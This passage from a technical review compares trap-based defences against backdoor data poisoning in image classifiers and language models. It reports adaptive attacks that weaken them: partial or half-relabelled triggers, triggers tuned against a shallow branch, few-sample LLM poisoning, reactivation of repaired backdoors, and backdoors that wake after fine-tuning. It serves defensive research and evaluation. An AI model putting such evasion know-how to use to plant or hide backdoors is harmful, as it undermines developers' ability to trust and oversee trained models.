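Increasing the clean data from 250 to 2,500 images raised accuracy by 12 points but had no consistent effect on attack success. The new head starts from random weights and is trained only on clean images, so none of its training examples links the trigger to "airplane". More images help it distinguish the classes better. The first stage, which does not use the clean images, determines whether the stem already makes a triggered automobile look like an airplane.

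The test without reconstruction supports this explanation, because 2,500 clean images did not make up for a stem that had learned the backdoor.

Trap and Replace already stops the ℓ2-invisible attack almost completely at its usual settings, so extra clean data can add little protection. The Trojan watermark would have been a more informative test because the defence stops it less completely. If clean photographs contain patterns similar to the watermark, the amount of clean data could affect how the new head treats those patterns.

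The last doubling of the holdout set added only 0.70 points of accuracy, but the stem could support a more accurate head. The original head, trained on the full poisoned set, reached 89.06% with a stem trained in the same way. A defender with more than 2,500 clean images should therefore be able to recover some of the remaining five points.

Those images must all be clean. A random sample of 2,500 from a training set that is 10% poisoned would contain about 250 poisoned images, so the defender must check every image in the sample or get clean ones from a trusted source. A defender who uses images set aside for testing, as Wang and colleagues suggest, can't also use those images for a fair test of the model.

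Other defences differ widely in how much clean data they need. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the method based on adaptive splitting used 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set (100 images), ESTI 1% (500), fine-pruning and neural attention distillation 5% (2,500), and PDB 10% (5,000). PDB lost more than twice as much accuracy on unpoisoned data as neural attention distillation, even though it used twice as much clean data.

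Neither the honeypot nor Trapping and Removing needs clean data for training, but the defender still needs some to measure the result. Suppose a tenth of the test images also carry the trigger and the false label, and two networks, one with the backdoor and one without, each classify 90% of the ordinary images correctly. The network without the backdoor would match about 81% of all the labels, because it would disagree with nearly all the false ones. The backdoored network would match about 91%, so a defender who relied on this test would choose the backdoored one.

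### Training time

Zhu and colleagues timed their method on CIFAR-10 with WRN-16-1. Ordinary training took 1,052 seconds, and Trapping and Removing took 1,332, or 27% longer. The six other methods they timed took between 2,159 and 13,691 seconds. DBD, which splits training into separate stages, was the slowest and took 13 times as long as ordinary training. PDB took 3,360 seconds and ESTI took 5,309.

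Trapping and Removing is fast because the defender trains one network once, with a shallow branch added. Several of the slower methods repeatedly sort the data or train more than one network. However, the comparison leaves out fine-pruning and anti-backdoor learning, which are probably among the fastest alternatives. Fine-pruning adds only pruning and a short period of fine-tuning to ordinary training, and anti-backdoor learning mainly changes the loss.

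The overhead may be larger for other architectures. For the vision transformers, the shallow branch had half as many blocks as the main network, so by block count it adds about 50% more computation. The three-block version stopped BadNets equally well and would halve that overhead.

Wang and colleagues do not report training times for Trap and Replace, but the second stage should be quick because it updates only the head. If it lasts 200 epochs like the first, it processes 500,000 images, compared with ten million in the first stage. Most of the overhead would come from training the reconstruction head in the first stage. Tang and colleagues' honeypot adds one transformer layer to RoBERTa-base's twelve, so it should increase computation by about a twelfth.

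The measured times are for a single run with settings already chosen. On a new data set, the defender would also have to choose α, the weight of the loss that pushes the two branches' predictions apart. Trying four values would take about 89 minutes at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured, roughly as long as one run of ESTI.

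## Tests against attackers who know the defence

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker chose a trigger without knowing that there would be a trap. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the poisoned data against it. The teams behind the three main designs each tested their own method against attackers of this kind:

| Defence | What the attacker tried | Attack success, comparison | Attack success, with the defence |
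|---|---|---|---|
| Trap and Replace | Backdoor in the layers before layer 14 | 93.64% | 4.32% |
| Trap and Replace | Backdoor in the layers before layer 12 | 90.62% | 4.56% |
| Trap and Replace | Backdoor in the layers before layer 10 | 84.65% | 0.68% |
| Honeypot | Fewer poisoned examples | 90.14% | 7.56% |
| Honeypot | Correct labels on half of the triggered examples | 93.89% | 18.31% |
| Honeypot | Only part of the trigger during training | 100.0% | 10.23% |
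| Honeypot | All three together | 91.22% | 24.90% |
| Trapping and Removing | Triggers that a network learns slowly | 99.99% | 0% |
| Trapping and Removing | Triggers that the shallow branch misses | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Trapping and Removing | Triggered images with features like those of clean ones | 80.84% | 1.90% |

The comparison column uses a different baseline for each method. For Trap and Replace, it gives the rate when the defender replaces the head but leaves out reconstruction. For the honeypot, it gives the rate for an ordinary model trained on the same poisoned data. For Trapping and Removing, it gives the rate for the network the attacker used to design the triggers, which is not the network the defender later trains.

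### A backdoor aimed below the classification head

Trap and Replace fails if the backdoor forms in the stem, so Wang and colleagues looked for an attack that would put it there. They chose the latent backdoor attack, which Yao and colleagues had designed in 2019 to survive transfer learning, where someone retrains only the last layers of a trained network. The defender does almost the same thing in the second stage of Trap and Replace. A latent backdoor ties the trigger to features inside the network as well as to the final answer, so the backdoor can still work with a new head.

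The head of WRN-16-1 consists of layers 12 to 14. The version of the attack aimed at the layers before layer 12 targets the stem's output directly, and the one aimed before layer 10 targets an earlier point in the stem. The version aimed before layer 14 includes layers 12 and 13, which the defender will reset, but it still succeeded 93.64% of the time after a replacement without reconstruction, so much of that backdoor must also have been in the stem.

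Reconstruction brought all three below 5%. Clean accuracy was between 84.52% and 85.43%, slightly higher than the same defence's 83.87% on unpoisoned data. Poisoning should not improve a classifier, so the set-up may have differed from that of the main experiments.

The test shows that reconstruction can protect the stem from the latent backdoor, an attack aimed at it, but this attack was no harder to stop than the ℓ2-invisible attack, which Wang and colleagues had already tried. Without reconstruction, the ℓ2-invisible attack succeeded 99.99% of the time after the head was replaced, more often than any version of the latent backdoor. Wang and colleagues also do not explain how an attacker who controls only the data gets a latent backdoor into a network that the defender trains.

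Yao and colleagues did not account for reconstruction when they designed their attack. An attacker who knew about it would probably look for a trigger that makes the stem keep the real object and add features of the target class. Such a trigger would satisfy the reconstruction loss and still mislead a new head. The ℓ2-invisible attack came close to this without being designed to, when the loss had a lower weight (λ₁ = 1). Nobody has reported whether a trigger designed to do this would work at the standard setting of λ₁ = 10.

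### Making the trigger harder for the honeypot

Tang and colleagues tested attackers who try to make poisoned examples harder to learn from the lower layers than clean ones. They took the methods from Qi and colleagues (2023), who studied how to make poisoned and clean examples look alike in a network's internal features. All four tests used RoBERTa-base and the trigger sentence "I watched a 3D movie". The paper does not name the data set, but the clean accuracies match those for film reviews. In the main experiments, a sentence trigger had a success rate of 7.71% on SST-2 and 6.56% on IMDB against the honeypot.

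Reducing the number of poisoned reviews made almost no difference to the defence. Tang and colleagues used the smallest number that still gave the attack a success rate above 90% on an undefended model, and the honeypot cut that rate to 7.56%. Using only part of the trigger sentence also made little difference. Each poisoned review contained three words from the sentence, while the test reviews contained all of it. The attack then succeeded 10.23% of the time, which is only slightly above the ordinary rate, and the main results varied by about two points between runs.

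Leaving correct labels on half of the triggered reviews had a larger effect, with attack success at 18.31%. This attack makes the trigger a less reliable sign of the target label, which should keep the honeypot from becoming confident. Suppose the target label is "positive", half of the triggered reviews are actually negative, and half of those keep their true label. A quarter of all triggered reviews are then labelled "negative", so a honeypot that has learned only the trigger should give "positive" a probability of about 75%. The rule for ignoring an example requires more than 94% when the average task loss is 0.6.

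By this calculation, the honeypot should have caught almost none of the poisoned reviews, yet the defence reduced attack success by four-fifths. The result without the defence is also puzzling. If half of the triggered negative reviews had the label "negative", training on them should not have led a model to classify such reviews as positive, but the undefended model did so 93.89% of the time. Perhaps most of the triggered reviews with correct labels were positive. The trigger would then still have predicted the label "positive" quite reliably, and the test would have been easier for the defence than it sounds.

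The three changes together raised attack success to 24.90%, more than three times the ordinary rate. Tang and colleagues emphasise that this is still below 25%, but it means an attacker can weaken the honeypot considerably with simple changes to the data, without any computation that targets the honeypot.

A sentence trigger is among the easiest for the honeypot to catch. The style trigger succeeded 20.87% of the time on SST-2 even without adaptation, and Tang and colleagues did not combine it with the three changes. They also did not test a trigger that depends on a sentence's meaning, which would challenge the design more directly.

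### Triggers tuned against the shallow branch

Trapping and Removing tests its defence against an attacker with more resources. Zhu and colleagues assume the attacker has all the clean training images, knows the architecture and can design triggers on a separate network, but cannot influence training after releasing the data. The changes to each image must be too small for a person to notice. In each test, the attacker trained a network on CIFAR-10 and adjusted the triggers at the same time.

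One attacker tried to make the backdoor slow to learn by looking for triggers that kept the network uncertain about the poisoned images, so that the shallow branch would not learn the backdoor early. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time on the attacker's ResNet-18. It never succeeded on a new network that the defender trained on the poisoned data with Trapping and Removing.

Another attacker accepted that the backdoor would be easy to learn but tried to keep it out of the trap. The attacker built a network with both branches and looked for triggers that the shallow branch would fail to recognise. This worked only in part, as the attack success rate in the attacker's network was 99.84% for the deep branch but still 55.59% for the shallow branch. In the defended network, the shallow branch again learned the poisoned images first, and the final attack success rate was 0.01%.

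The remaining test targeted the losses that keep the two branches apart. The attacker made the features of each triggered image resemble those of the same image without the trigger, which should make poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones. This weakened the attacker's own network, which had an attack success rate of 80.84% and a clean accuracy of only 75.58%. With the defence, the rates were 1.90% and 90.03%. Zhu and colleagues write that this attack left more of the backdoor in the deep branch than the other two did, but the remainder must be small, because ordinary mistakes spread evenly over the wrong classes would produce a success rate of about 1.1%.

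### A strong defence or a weak attack?

Zhu and colleagues attribute these results largely to poor transfer, meaning that triggers the attacker has tuned on one network work less well on another that starts from different random weights. If they are right, the trap deserves less credit than the figures suggest, because an ordinary network with new starting weights might have been just as safe.

Zhu and colleagues do not report a simple control, which would be to train an ordinary network from scratch on the same poisoned images and measure attack success there. If attack success remained near 100%, the trap would explain the drop to zero, but if it fell to a few per cent, the test would provide almost no evidence about the trap.

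Poor transfer is plausible because the attacker computes a separate pattern for each poisoned image, so the patterns need not have anything in common that a new network could learn. The search for triggers also lasted only ten epochs, with three adjustments to a trigger at a time, while the defended networks in the main experiments trained for 200 epochs. The attacker's network did not include the four losses that contribute most to the finished defence in any of the three tests, so the attacker never optimised triggers against the complete defence.

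The near-zero rates nevertheless suggest that the triggers carried over to some extent. In the first test, the defended network had a clean accuracy of 94.49%. If it had ignored the triggers, it would have mistaken about 55 of the 9,000 test images from other classes for "airplane", but the reported rate was 0%. In the second test, it would have made about 58 such mistakes, but the reported rate of 0.01% corresponds to one. Most likely, the deep branch recognised the triggers and treated them as evidence against "airplane", as it seems to have done with BadNets. The shallow branch's early success with the poisoned images in the second test also supports this explanation. If so, the trap did more than Zhu and colleagues claim, at least in those two tests.

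Poor transfer would also hinder an attacker, who cannot choose the defender's random starting weights, but not all triggers transfer poorly. A white square in the corner works on practically any network, because every network can learn it. The difficulty for the attacker is finding a trigger that every stem can learn but no trap can. An attacker could try to design one on many networks at once, which Zhu and colleagues did not try.

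An attacker may not need to compute anything. The WaNet and Dynamic attacks predate Trapping and Removing, but they usually succeeded when the shallow branch was the wrong size. An attacker who knows the architecture also knows the size of the branch, and could try different warps and patterns to find one that the branch learns too slowly. This is the most obvious threat to the method, but none of the three adaptive tests covers it.

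### Few poisoned examples

An attacker can also keep the trigger unchanged and poison very few training examples, which leaves the trap little to learn from. Wang and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 5% to 20%, Tang and colleagues from 2.5% to 12.5%, and Zhu and colleagues from 1% to 50%. Tang and colleagues do not give the rate for their test with the smallest workable number of poisoned examples.

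For clean-label attacks, Zhu and colleagues count the poisoning rate within the target class, so 10% means 500 images instead of 5,000. They left out SIG and the label-consistent attack at 1% because these attacks are already weak at 10%. That is reasonable, since an attack that fails anyway cannot show whether a defence works, but it means the lowest rates were tested only with dirty-label attacks.

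Even 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and several attacks work on an undefended network with 250 or fewer. Neither team that developed an image method tested it on CIFAR-10 with so few. The honeypot result is more reassuring, because Tang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate until the attack only just worked. But they required a success rate of 90%, and many attackers would be satisfied with much less.

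The percentage of poisoned data becomes even less informative with larger data sets. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger models, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant. If the documents are of similar length, their share of the training data is about 43 times smaller in the largest set than in the smallest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

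This could be a serious problem for traps, which need the backdoor to be learned early as well as easily. In the idealised calculation with gradients of equal length, the gradients from 500 poisoned images added up to more than those from the clean images over one pass through CIFAR-10. With 43 times as many clean examples, the clean gradients would add up to about 1,460, almost three times the poisoned total, and the trap might no longer learn the backdoor first. Yet the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the backdoor would still form in the main network. The worst case for a trap is an attack with just enough poison for the backdoor to reach the stem eventually, but too little for the trap to learn it first.

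The honeypot would also need a longer warm-up if poisoned sentences were rare. If it needed 640 of them, the number that was enough on SST-2, and only one sentence in 10,000 carried the trigger, the warm-up would have to cover 6.4 million sentences. A separate warm-up of one epoch is practical when fine-tuning a model on a small data set. In pretraining, however, developers typically go through most of the text only about once, so the warm-up could use up much of the data before the main model had learned anything.

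None of the three teams tested a trap during language model pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test traps, so their work shows only that low poisoning rates deserve attention.

### Gone or dormant?

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) finds that backdoors remain in networks that a defender has repaired after training, even though the original trigger no longer works. The paper introduces the backdoor existence coefficient, a score for how much of a backdoor remains, and shows that an attacker can reactivate the backdoor by making a tiny, carefully chosen change to the original trigger. Even an attacker who could only send inputs to the repaired network and observe its answers could do this.

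*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) applies such a test to its own method and two other repairs, FT-SAM and SAU, on German traffic signs. The attacker can query the repaired network without limit, sees its probabilities for all classes and computes a separate change for each image. Against the paper's own method, the reactivated attack succeeded at least 50% of the time in half of the scenarios. SAU resisted slightly better, and FT-SAM about equally well.

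In the same experiment, the three methods barely differed in how often the repaired networks gave the reactivated images their true labels. SAU kept more images out of the target class, but its network still put many of them in other wrong classes. Trapping and Removing may have the same weakness, because the trigger seems to push its stem's predictions away from the target label instead of having no effect.

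*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes a backdoor designed so that its trigger has no effect when the owner first deploys the model. The backdoor becomes active only after the owner fine-tunes the model on harmless data, with no further action by the attacker. Even a defender who tested the exact trigger before release would find nothing wrong.

These findings concern repaired models or backdoors built to stay hidden, and they may not apply equally to traps. A repair starts with a network that has fully learned the backdoor, whereas a trap is supposed to keep the stem from learning it. If the trap works, an attacker has less to reactivate. But none of the three trap papers includes a reactivation test, and each design leaves something that such a test could find.

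In Trap and Replace, the stem still carries information about the trigger, but a small change to the trigger is probably less dangerous than poisoned data in a later update, from which the network could relearn the backdoor. With the honeypot, the main model may have learned a weak version of the backdoor from any poisoned examples that escaped the rule, and a stronger trigger might activate it. Trapping and Removing keeps the shared classifier, so an attacker might look for a change to the image that makes the deep branch produce the features that the shallow branch used for "airplane".

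A reactivation test needs a control, because small, carefully chosen changes to an input can make even a network trained on clean data misclassify it. If an attacker succeeds 60% of the time against the stem and 55% of the time against a network that has never seen the trigger, most of that success is not due to a backdoor. Only the 5-point difference is evidence that part of the backdoor has survived.

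### What a convincing test would include

The attacker should test candidate triggers against the complete defence, with the same losses, branch size and schedule as the defender, and on several networks with different starting weights. The attacker would then discard any trigger that works only on the network where it was found. This need not take much computing time. At the training speed that Zhu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, an attacker could try 50 candidate triggers against Trapping and Removing in about 18.5 hours on a single graphics card.

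Researchers should also test each candidate attack on an ordinary network newly trained on the same poisoned data. An attack that fails on this network can't show whether the trap works, so they should leave it out of the average. For the remaining attacks, they should increase the attacker's effort step by step and report the success rate at each level. A success rate that stays low as the search gets ten or a hundred times longer is much better evidence that the defence works than a single low rate from a short search.

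The triggers should include some that are hard for the trap in principle, such as an object seen from different angles or a topic that writers can mention in many different words, rather than only small variations on triggers it already catches. The tests should go down to the smallest number of poisoned examples that still plants a working backdoor in an undefended network, and the report should give the number as both a count and a percentage.

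The defender must choose the settings before the attack and without seeing the trigger. Otherwise the researchers can quietly adjust the strength of the reconstruction loss, the honeypot's cut-off or the size of the shallow branch until the defence works. A method that works only after such adjustments could fail in practice without its owner noticing.

Researchers should report the attack success rate alongside the rate for a network trained on clean data and the share of triggered images that still get their true label. That share would show whether the stem ignores the trigger or only avoids the attacker's target label. Researchers could test for a dormant backdoor by fine-tuning the finished stem on small numbers of poisoned examples and counting how many it needs before the attack works again. If it needs far fewer than a network trained on clean data, the stem has kept part of the backdoor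 that the trap was supposed to capture.

Finally, someone other than the defence's developers should carry out the attack. When Graf and colleagues retested denoised product of experts, it lost almost all its protection against a syntax trigger, even though they had not adapted the attack to the defence.
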